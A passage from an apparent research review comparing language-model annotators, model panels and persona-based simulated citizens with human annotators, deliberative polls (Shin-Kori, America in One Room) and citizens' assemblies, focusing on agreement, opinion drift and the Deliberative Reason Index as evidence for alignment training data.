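Nakamura and colleagues provide stronger evidence for recent models, although their models labeled texts without conferring. The three researchers and 13 models followed the same written instructions on 14 classification tasks from published political science. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the researchers. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, while those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

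Models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or instructions, not from mistakes by the models. When they clarified the instructions for one task, their own agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Clearer instructions wouldn't always resolve disagreements about ethics. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, the annotators apparently understood the stories and still disagreed about what was right, so defining a "private talk" more precisely wouldn't settle whether to have one.

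Models can also estimate what share of a group would hold each view, which preserves the minority view as a percentage. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what share of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, and compared the estimates with the judgments of at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women.

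That is useful when a developer can afford only a few labels, but not very precise. Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. The average of three women's yes-or-no labels would typically miss that figure by about 26 percentage points, and the average of five by about 20. A large sample of women would do much better than the model.

Amin and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering could make the estimates worse. The models tended to shift from predicting what people would say to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Discussion between agents might have the same effect, since arguing about the correct verdict doesn't require them to estimate how many people hold each view.

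### Why agreement among models can mislead

Models agreed with one another far more than people did on the preference data that *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) generated for training Chinese-language models. Three doctoral students and six models compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts, without discussing them before choosing. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 pairs of models agreed more than 90% of the time, and the other two just under 90%.

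As with the workplace dilemmas, the models agreed with the students (about 83% of the time on average) more than the students agreed with one another. The criteria were relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, so the results concern the quality of answers more than values. Even on these criteria, the models' labels would have suited some students' taste better than others', since they matched one student about 87% of the time and another only 78%.

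Models may agree closely only because similar training gave them similar biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Adding another model with the same bias would provide little new evidence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 people for each item, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

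effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models thus provided about as much information as two independent ones. The same calculation gave 5.79 effective votes for human annotators. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

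The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. Possible causes include an overly literal reading of the rules and a shared tendency to avoid giving top marks.

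### Votes, reviewers and debate

Combining models can still help a little. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about US elections, found that a vote among three models generally matched human majority labels better than single models did. Using five models made agreement slightly worse, and satire remained difficult.

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, tested a panel in which three models label an item and explain their choices, and a fourth reads the explanations and decides. The seven tasks ranged from classifying social media posts to judging whether an image fits its caption, and each item had five human labels. An answer counts as correct if at least two of the five people gave it, so either side of a three-to-two split is acceptable.

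| System | Correct answers | Average agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| One model that reasons step by step | 64.1% | 58.2 |
| Basic panel | 65.4% | 58.7 |
| One model with the best rival method for improving its instructions | 69.8% | 59.9 |
| Panel with the same method | 70.2% | 59.9 |
| Panel with the researchers' own method | 74.7% | 61.6 |
| People | 88.9% | 63.6 |

The basic panel was barely better than one model. The larger gains came from methods that used human labels to find mistakes and rewrite the instructions. When a single model and a panel used the same method, the panel led by less than half a point.

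The agreement score is mostly the group's kappa multiplied by 100, with the model added as a sixth annotator. Ke and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well a model fits the distribution of human labels, but a panel can raise it by siding with the majority. In the workplace dilemmas example, adding the panel as an eleventh annotator would raise the group's kappa from 0.07 to 0.13.

None of these panels held a real debate, so their results can't show whether debate beats voting on subjective labels. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) gives a reason for caution from code checking, a task with known answers. One round of debate among seven models raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. To test debate on values, researchers would need to give the same dilemmas to a voting panel and a debating panel, then compare both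 panels' answers with many human judgments of each dilemma.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effects of removing human disagreement from training data. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed 85% of the time. The researchers handled these differences in five ways, trained seven models on each version of the data and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

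| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Use the average, rounded to the nearest point | 0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). Majority voting was only slightly better than using one person's rating.

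The amount of data may be part of the explanation, since few answers had unanimous ratings and the last version was probably much smaller than the others. But averaging also reduces the data, to one label per answer, and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. Suppose two people disagree that an answer is toxic, giving it a 2, and a third strongly agrees, giving it a 5. Using the majority rating, 2, ignores the third person's view. The average is 3, so that view still has some influence. Keeping only unanimous ratings removes the answer from the training data.

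The result is limited by its use of GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' toxicity, though those scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. Lower toxicity also doesn't guarantee fair representation, because a model can become less toxic while reflecting one group's sense of offense more than another's. Men in the study rated answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became less toxic than those trained on men's.

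The experiment used only human raters, so it doesn't show that disagreement among models is equally valuable. Still, it gives developers a reason to store each agent's first verdict along with the discussion's final one, because the final verdict alone doesn't show whether the agents initially disagreed. Doing so would take almost no extra storage.

Those early disagreements can also help developers decide where to spend money on human labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues had six models label remarks from tutoring sessions, then asked experts to label and explain cases where the models strongly disagreed. Models given instructions revised with those explanations matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for models given instructions the experts had developed over six months. This approach would miss questions where all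 the models agree with one another but not with people, like the 51 items in Kohli's experiment, so developers also need human labels for a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

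## Simulated citizens against surveys and deliberative polls

Unlike a deliberative poll, annotators' answers can't show what people would think after a discussion, because annotators usually label items alone. James Fishkin of Stanford University devised deliberative polling in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers first survey a random, representative sample about an issue. They then send its members balanced briefing materials and invite them to meet for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to experts and politicians from opposing sides. Then they answer the original survey again. The lab treats the changes in their answers as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged.

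The changes can be large. In a 2011 South Korean poll, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* reports that support for more proportional representation rose from 27% to 70% in a 2023 poll on Korean electoral reform. Participants don't have to agree, since the result is the share of people on each side.

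A poll of simulated citizens would cost far less than a poll of real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that such a poll must meet before it can stand in for a public. The agents must start with the opinions of the groups they represent, and their discussion must affect their conclusions.

### Personas that answer surveys

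*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) gave early reason to doubt the first condition. It found that models' opinions poorly matched those of demographic groups in US surveys.

Jang and colleagues tested newer models on Korean opinion. They took 640 personas from a public collection, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona also had an occupation, a household and a written life story. The main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, answered as each persona eight questions from two national surveys, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate. Each question offered two positions, such as putting environmental protection or economic growth first. They repeated the survey with five other models.

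On average, the share of GPT-6-sol personas choosing a position differed by 29 percentage points from the share of real people in the same demographic group. The average gap was at least 21 points in every group. The personas also agreed with one another far more than the public did. For example, 98% of them chose looser income limits on housing loans over priority housing for young families, while the public split 53 to 47, so a developer who saw only the personas' answers would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone agreed.

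The personas also failed to reproduce the differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where one group of real people favored a position more than another, the personas matched the direction 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. Some of those human differences are small enough to be sampling error, but the personas did no better where the human groups differed by more than five points, matching the direction 14 times and reversing it 19 times. For instance, personas aged 60 and over were the age group least likely to prefer stronger environmental penalties to voluntary efforts, but real people of that age preferred the penalties more often than people under 30 did.

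The personas also varied little within each demographic group. In a version that used the original survey questions, respondents picked their first and second choices from eight or nine options on three of the environmental questions. Two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two GPT-6-sol personas. Even a demographically diverse group of such personas therefore has much less to disagree about than a similar group of people.

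Adding the four demographic facts to a prompt with no persona reduced the average gap per question from 41 points to 30. Adding the life story barely changed the average gap, which was then 31 points, but it greatly changed some answers. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol always chose renewable energy over recycling technology as the priority for development. With demographic facts, 76% of personas chose renewable energy, and with life stories only 12% did. The public was almost evenly split. Extra detail in a persona can therefore reverse a panel's majority without making the panel more representative.

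The mismatch appeared in all six models, and in the US as well as Korea. The models' average gaps ranged from 23 to 31 points, and none matched the direction of group differences in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons. American personas answering in English missed US survey results by 33 points. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that use it.

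### Debates and sealed monologues

In the second condition, Jang and colleagues had six personas debate a question, with three on each side according to their survey answers. The agents spoke in random order for three rounds, writing two to four sentences at a time, and each could read everything said so far. Before the debate and after every round, each agent also chose a side in private, and these choices were left out of the conversation.

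Between 35% and 50% of the agents had changed sides by the end, and most of the evenly divided rooms developed a clear majority. The agents also responded to one another more as the debate went on. These results are consistent with deliberation, but an agent might also change its mind just by writing about the issue several times, and the experiments on utilitarian groups and partisan debates did not rule this out.

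The researchers therefore ran the same rooms as sealed monologues, a control condition in which each agent speaks for three rounds and sees only its own earlier turns. The agent cannot conform to the others or learn from them, so any change must have another cause. The table gives the percentage of GPT-6-sol agents that chose the first of the two positions. Every room started at 50%.

| Position | Public | All personas, surveyed alone | After debate | After monologue |
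|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
| Climate adaptation before a change of energy sources | 70 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| More childcare support before a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 93 | 97 |
| Tax benefits before cash for families | 56 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
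| Looser loan limits before priority housing | 53 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

(The eighth question is missing because too few personas took the minority side to fill a balanced room.)

On most questions, the debates and monologues ended in nearly the same place, on the side most personas had favored when surveyed alone. On six of the seven questions, groups in which everyone began on one side also ended close to those in which everyone began on the other. This is strong evidence for the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues suspected, in which agents return to their underlying model's usual answer.

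Part of the drift could be a correction of unusual first answers. Only about 20 of the 640 personas opposed putting climate adaptation first, so the researchers had to reuse the same few, and some of these personas' first answers may have been flukes. But when the researchers repeated the survey without letting the agents speak, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed and the rooms stayed close to an even split. Writing about the issue therefore seems to move a whole room to one side.

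The other agents had some influence. On environmental penalties, the one question that divided the personas, debates ended with 0.55 more agents out of six favoring penalties than monologues did. Individual rooms also differed by an average of 0.32 more agents between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. But across all questions, the average effect of debate was less than half an agent per room for five of the six models, and might have been slightly larger for Qwen-3.8-flash.

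If the monologue control gives the same verdict as a live debate, the agents in the debate may still have considered one another's reasons. A good argument from another agent and an agent's own writing might each be enough to change its answer. But a developer who wants only the verdict gains little from the debate, and the debate is no evidence that reasons from different perspectives produced the verdict.

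### One sentence that stops the drift

In another version, each agent's first speaking prompt included a line naming the side the agent had chosen in the survey. With that line, no GPT-6-sol agent changed sides, compared with 48% without it. For the other five models, 1% to 15% of agents changed sides with the line and 40% to 49% without it. Making the agent argue its position before the debate had a similar effect.

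One sentence in the prompt can therefore determine whether the same personas reach near unanimity or stay split three to three. A developer who saw only the final verdicts might mistake the near unanimity for consensus and the split for deep disagreement.

An agent's own earlier statements appear to keep it from changing sides. In a separate run, no agent that had argued an assigned side later switched. When Jang and colleagues hid the agent's own turns before asking for its private choice, 47% chose the other side. Hiding the turns of another agent on the same side had no such effect. They can't say whether the agent is being consistent, has persuaded itself or treats its stated position as an instruction.

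The quality of a transcript doesn't show whether the agents influenced one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the debates on measures that political scientists use for human deliberation. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored higher for respect than rooms in which someone did (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2). The two groups scored about the same for the quality of their reasons, and monologues scored slightly higher than debates on that measure. Two of the researchers scored a sample by hand and often disagreed with each other and with the models, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, developers have no reason from these results to assume that filtering for well-argued transcripts would select the discussions in which agents influenced one another.

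### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

A comparison with real deliberation has to include how people's views changed as well as what they thought at first. Jang and colleagues used a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll that decided whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had halted construction and promised to follow the citizens' decision. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reported that 59.5% of the 471 participants voted to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it for good, though 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power.

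Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, matching the panel's mix of sex, age and opinion. They gave each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not that person's view on the reactors. The agents answered a survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and then debated in groups of six.

The table gives the percentage in favor of resuming construction among those who chose a side:

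| | At first | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

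The real panel stayed close to 59% during its discussions, while every model's agents ended with a majority for halting construction. Most monologues again ended with results close to those of the debates. All six models correctly named the winning side when the researchers asked them directly. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one didn't bring any model more than two points closer to the panel.

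The panel's steady 59% support for resuming excludes the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The 59% held steady because both camps grew in roughly the same proportion. A simulation that kept its agents' opinions fixed would match that figure without reproducing how people made up their minds. The organizers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can tell how many participants switched sides.

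The agents identified the more supportive group more reliably here than in the national surveys. Where real groups differed by more than five points at the start, the models chose correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The records included party affiliation, which may have predicted views on nuclear power better than age or education predicted views on housing. But the models' estimates of the groups' support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

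The simulated session also involved much less information and discussion than the real one. Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, describes the real program as lasting 33 days. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures, then met for three days of presentations, moderated discussions and questions to each side. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and spoke three times. This could explain some of the difference in how opinions changed, but it can't explain why the agents' opinions differed from the participants' at the start.

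The real deliberative poll also fell short of an ideal exchange of reasons. Participedia notes complaints that an hour was too short for groups of nine or ten. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, found that many participants used the final survey's question about follow-up measures to ask for help for people living near nuclear plants. The video lectures had spent about five seconds on that subject, but the campaign against the reactors had raised it in a presentation just before the survey. Kim and Yim blame recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information, though participants may simply have heard a good point late. Either way, they responded to something a speaker told them, which mostly didn't happen in the simulated debates.

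### The same argument from different speakers

Jang and colleagues also tested whether it matters who makes an argument. They gave each Shin-Kori agent a statement opposing its current position and changed only the label on it. The table gives the percentage of agents that switched sides:

| Label on the argument | GPT-6-sol | GPT-6-luna | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
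| The agent's own last turn | 92.6 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| No label | 74.5 | 91.0 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 36.1 | 42.4 |
| An expert | 33.5 | 76.3 | 41.6 | 21.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| Another participant | 18.1 | 57.0 | 19.5 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 11.2 |

The words were the same each time, so the quality of the argument can't explain the differences within a column. An argument attributed to another participant was always less effective than one without a label. This is a problem for any simulated discussion, where nearly all the new arguments come from other participants. Attributing the argument to an expert worked better than attributing it to a participant with every model except Claude, but still worse than leaving it unlabeled. Perhaps an agent treats an unlabeled statement as background information and is more likely to disagree with one attributed to a speaker.

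The top row is consistent with the effect of restating a position. When an agent has just read a statement that opposes its view but is presented as its own, it usually adopts the view in the statement. The agents' opinions seem to depend heavily on what the transcript attributes to them.

### America in One Room

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) made a similar comparison with America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters. They gave five models personas with the voters' party and 12 other characteristics. The personas answered questions, read balanced briefing materials and answered again without seeing their first answers. Only GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions. The other four models answered 20, and three of those models used only 100 personas.

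The main results concern five statements about supporters of the opposing party, such as "They are not thinking clearly." Respondents rated their agreement from 0 to 10.

| Respondents | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab conclude that people became less hostile to the other party, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. The other three models' personas became less hostile, by five to seven times as much as people did.

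That multiple is misleading, though, because one of the five statements is favorable to opponents. It says that they "have good reasons", though there are better ones on the other side. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which the average counts as greater hostility. If this statement is scored in reverse, so that a lower number always means less hostility, people's average change becomes −0.62 and Gemini's −1.31. Gemini's personas then moved about twice as far as people, not six or seven times as far. GPT-5.1's change is +0.53 with reverse scoring, so it moved in the wrong direction under either method.

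Individuals also changed more than the averages show. A typical person's answer to these statements moved by about two points, but many of the movements canceled out. GPT-5.1's personas stayed within a point of their starting answers about twice as often as people did. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, moving in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47 questions, compared with four of the five about the other party.

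In one control, which resembles the sealed monologue, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, chess and gardening. Gemini's and GPT-5.1's personas both became less hostile by 0.75 points. For Gemini, this was more than half of the change measured with the political briefing. Something about the second prompt other than its political content apparently changes the answers. The political briefing also had an effect of its own, since it moved the two models in opposite directions relative to this control.

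The voters had also spent time in moderated groups and heard competing experts, while the personas in the main test only read. In a smaller trial, Wali and Tayyab let the agents see one another's responses. GPT-5.1's change shrank from +0.50 to +0.17, which brought it closer to the human figure, but Gemini's grew to 18 times the human figure by their scoring.

### Starting from a person's real opinion

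Agents might do better if they didn't have to guess what people thought at the start. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their agreement again. Six models tried to predict each person's second rating from the first rating, the comments and a profile of that person.

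Given the real first rating, five of the six models showed no significant tendency to err in one direction. Llama 3.3 did, but only by 0.12 points. Individual predictions were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average, so the models were much better at estimating the average rating than at predicting a particular person's. When the models had to guess the first rating too, all six made significant directional errors. Leaving demographic or personality information out of the profile made no consistent difference.

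The models also changed their ratings differently from people. Most noticeably, people more often kept their original view but tended to move further when they changed it. Agents that keep making small adjustments could reach agreement in a discussion where people would keep their original views.

Participants and models also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were. For every model, the correlation between a person's ranking and the matching simulation's was close to zero. People disagreed considerably, so part of this may reflect personal taste that no model could predict. But each model tended to favor the same comments whatever persona it was given. If agents share the same taste in arguments, an argument that convinces all of them may have little effect on a mixed group of people.

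Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round of updates can take agents further from the people they represent, even if the agents begin with real opinions. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this from real conversations in *DEBATE*. They recorded 2,788 Americans in groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement, talked with each of the other members in turn and rated the statement again. The researchers then replaced each person with an agent that had the same demographic details, opening opinion and first post.

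The standard deviation of private opinions within groups, on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among humans and by 0.34 among agents running on a small Llama model. In one example, a person who certainly disagreed that mainstream news organizations do a good job held the same view at the end, while the corresponding agent announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

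Training the model on other groups' conversations reduced the fall to 0.06, and the agent in the example kept its opinion. So language models don't inevitably agree too much. But the training required thousands of recorded human conversations, and Chuang and colleagues still found differences in how individual opinions changed. A developer who uses agents to avoid collecting human data would still have to collect a lot of it to get this improvement.

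### Predicting a public and giving good advice

None of these experiments tested value labels for training. A model can give good advice about a coworker who takes credit for others' work without being able to predict how many Koreans prefer tax benefits to cash. Its advice could be thoughtful even if few people would have given it. Many of the survey questions are also about policy priorities, which depend on facts and personal circumstances as well as moral values.

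An accurate simulation wouldn't necessarily produce good labels either. In a 2007 deliberative poll in Sofia, the share of participants who agreed that Roma should live in separate neighborhoods fell from 43% to 21%, but the share who agreed that Roma neighborhoods "breed crime and disease" rose from 60% to 69%. An accurate simulation would reproduce the prejudice in both results.

The experiments matter more for one claim about training data, that a consensus among simulated citizens shows what real citizens would conclude after discussion. Jang and colleagues' agents met neither condition for that claim. Researchers separately use the Deliberative Reason Index to measure whether a group's preferences become more consistent with its reasons. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls for another purpose in AI research, taking four American polls as a standard for judging how conversations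 with models influence users' views.

### Using agents to collect arguments

Jang and colleagues suggest that simulated discussions may still be useful for finding arguments. Their GPT-6-sol agents averaged 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and 76% gave reasons for both sides. Officials could look through such discussions for objections they had missed, and citizens could use them to understand why others disagree. The researchers propose tools that show the main positions at a glance, trace how each agent's reasons developed and compare discussions held under different conditions.

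This use requires less of the agents, because an argument about where to store nuclear waste can be worth considering whether 10% or 60% of the public would make it, and a reader can judge it without trusting the agents' vote. For alignment training, a developer could keep the arguments on both sides and discard the verdict. That would suit a model meant to present a range of reasonable answers, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism.

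If the goal is to collect arguments, agreement may even hinder it. In rooms where the agents held their positions, 86% of them gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% in rooms where agents changed their minds. A developer could therefore collect more balanced arguments by adding the one-line reminder of each agent's position. The monologues also scored well, which suggests that separate essays might achieve much of the same result.

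Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the case for this use remains untested. Their surveys record people's opinions but not their arguments, so the researchers can't use them to check whether real groups would give the same reasons as the agents. A long list of reasons could still leave out what matters most to the people affected. The written answers that Kim and Yim studied suggest one possible test, which is to see whether agents debating the reactors would bring up compensation for people who live nearby.

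## Model groups against citizens' assemblies

A deliberative poll shows how many people end up on each side, but not whether they came to understand one another's reasons. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) propose this understanding as an ideal outcome and call it meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how considerations bear on the options. People can reach it and still disagree about what to do. Two citizens might take opposite sides on nuclear power while both accept that the choice depends on whether accidents or climate change is the greater danger.

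Researchers measure meta-consensus in citizens' assemblies, where members of the public, usually selected at random, study an issue together and recommend what to do. They have also measured it in groups of language models, so the models can be compared with people without having to reach the same verdict.

### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) describes the measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants privately rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a shorter list of policies, before and after deliberating. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. Each correlation runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). If a group has meta-consensus, the two correlations should be close, because people who mostly agree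 on the statements should mostly agree on the policies too.

Maurice Flechtner of the University of Zurich gives this formula in *The Deliberative Deficit*:

index = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × sum of |agreement on considerations − agreement on policies|

One of the real cases was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. The statements and policies below are shortened from its survey, but the three participants are invented. Each participant rates every statement from 1 (agree least) to 4 (agree most).

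| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion from the track damages the coral reefs | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| World Heritage areas should not be developed | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| The track's most important use is tourism | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The track gives quick access to remote areas | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Policies, from best to worst | Close, keep, pave | Keep, close, pave | Pave, keep, close |

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies | Difference |
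|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A and C | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B and C | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.6. A and C disagree about everything but don't lower the score, because their disagreement over the road matches their disagreement over what matters.

Suppose B gives in and adopts C's ranking of the policies without changing any rating. The differences become 1.8, 0 and 1.8, and the index falls to 1 − (2/3) × 3.6 = −1.4. (The formula can go below −1, which Flechtner gives as the lowest possible value.) The index therefore falls when people conform on the policies alone. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it would rise if people conformed on both the considerations and the policies.

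If all three gave identical answers, every correlation would be 1 and the index would reach its maximum of 1. Five copies of one model could get that score without any discussion. Flechtner therefore measures diversity separately, treating each participant's survey answers as a point in space and averaging the distances between the points.

In 19 deliberative forums, Niemeyer and colleagues found that taking part raised the index by an average of 0.113. The Queensland jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, a control group that only took the survey twice didn't improve. Scores are strictly comparable only when they come from the same survey. The formula also matters, because *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, offers both an original and an adjusted version.

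### Five agents in an assembly

Flechtner's main evidence comes from DelibSim, a simulation introduced in *Can LLMs deliberate?* Each run puts five agents in a citizens' assembly on one of 12 topics that real assemblies had discussed. The agents speak for two rounds in random order and can read everything said so far. The 11 configurations used models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and two configurations mixed models from different companies in one group.

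The agents took the human participants' survey twice. In a third of the runs, they had no discussion between the two surveys. In another third, they had a discussion with a short instruction to deliberate, and in the rest, they had one with a detailed instruction about giving reasons, considering other perspectives and seeking the common good. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs.

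| | People | Models, short instruction | Models, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of talk (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 for both together | |
| Gain in the index | 0.099 | Not reliably above zero | 0.029 |
| Spread before | 18.78 | 6.56 | 6.51 |
| Spread after | 17.57 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Change in spread | −1.21 | +0.37 | +0.26 |

The models' discussions scored about as high as people's on AQuA, an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to rate how well speakers justify their views, show respect and engage with opponents. The human score comes from a different event, the European deliberative poll that Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) analyzed in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*.

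As in the simulated Korean debates, high-quality talk is weak evidence of deliberation. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list the substance of arguments and the speaker's sincerity among the things the Discourse Quality Index fails to capture. Models are also better at some parts of deliberation than others. In the earlier *Towards Deliberating Agents*, GPT-4o scored 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning but only 2.43 for storytelling.

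Even with the detailed instruction, the models' gain in the index was less than a third of the human gain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.076. The change varied widely by topic. The index rose by about 0.24 on the future of an old timber bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that models deliberate better about practical questions than about ethically contested ones, but he calls the topic-level results suggestive because there were only 12 topics.

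Results from human assemblies are similarly uneven. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) compared 22 assemblies and found no significant gain in eight, including three where the index fell. One of the two routes to a large gain was to give ordinary citizens real influence over a simple issue, and the paper's example is the same Fremantle bridge. The models' success with the bridge may therefore be due more to the topic than to the models.

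The clearest difference is in diversity. The agents started with about a third of the human participants' spread, and mixing models from different companies raised it only to about 9.5, half the human level. The humans' spread then fell by 6% while the agents' grew by 4% to 6%, but the agents still ended much closer to one another than the humans did.

### Personas built from real participants

Flechtner also tested whether personas would make the agents behave more like people. For three of the topics, he sorted the real participants into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations. A model wrote a description of each cluster's outlook, and another model checked that a reader could infer the cluster's main views from it. Each group of five agents then received one persona per cluster. The trial covered 60 deliberations with two models.

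| | Agents with personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Spread before | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in the index | −0.058 (not significant) | +0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on policies | −0.008 (not significant) | +0.104 |

The personas made the agents more diverse than the people but didn't improve the index. Among people, agreement on policies rose more than agreement on considerations, while among the agents only agreement on considerations rose. Flechtner infers that people adjust their policy preferences to fit the considerations they share, whereas models tend to change their considerations to fit the policies they prefer.

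The second half of that inference is doubtful, because if the agents had adjusted their considerations to match their policies, the two kinds of agreement should have become more alike and the index should have risen.

The agents' instructions may explain the fixed policies more simply. Flechtner built the clusters from considerations alone so that agents would work out their own policy preferences. But the prompt for writing the personas asked which policies each one would support or oppose, and the agents were then told to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the survey and the discussion. One printed persona favors public investment in nuclear power, and an agent that kept favoring it may just have been following instructions. Jang and colleagues likewise kept their simulated Korean citizens from changing sides by stating each agent's position in one line.

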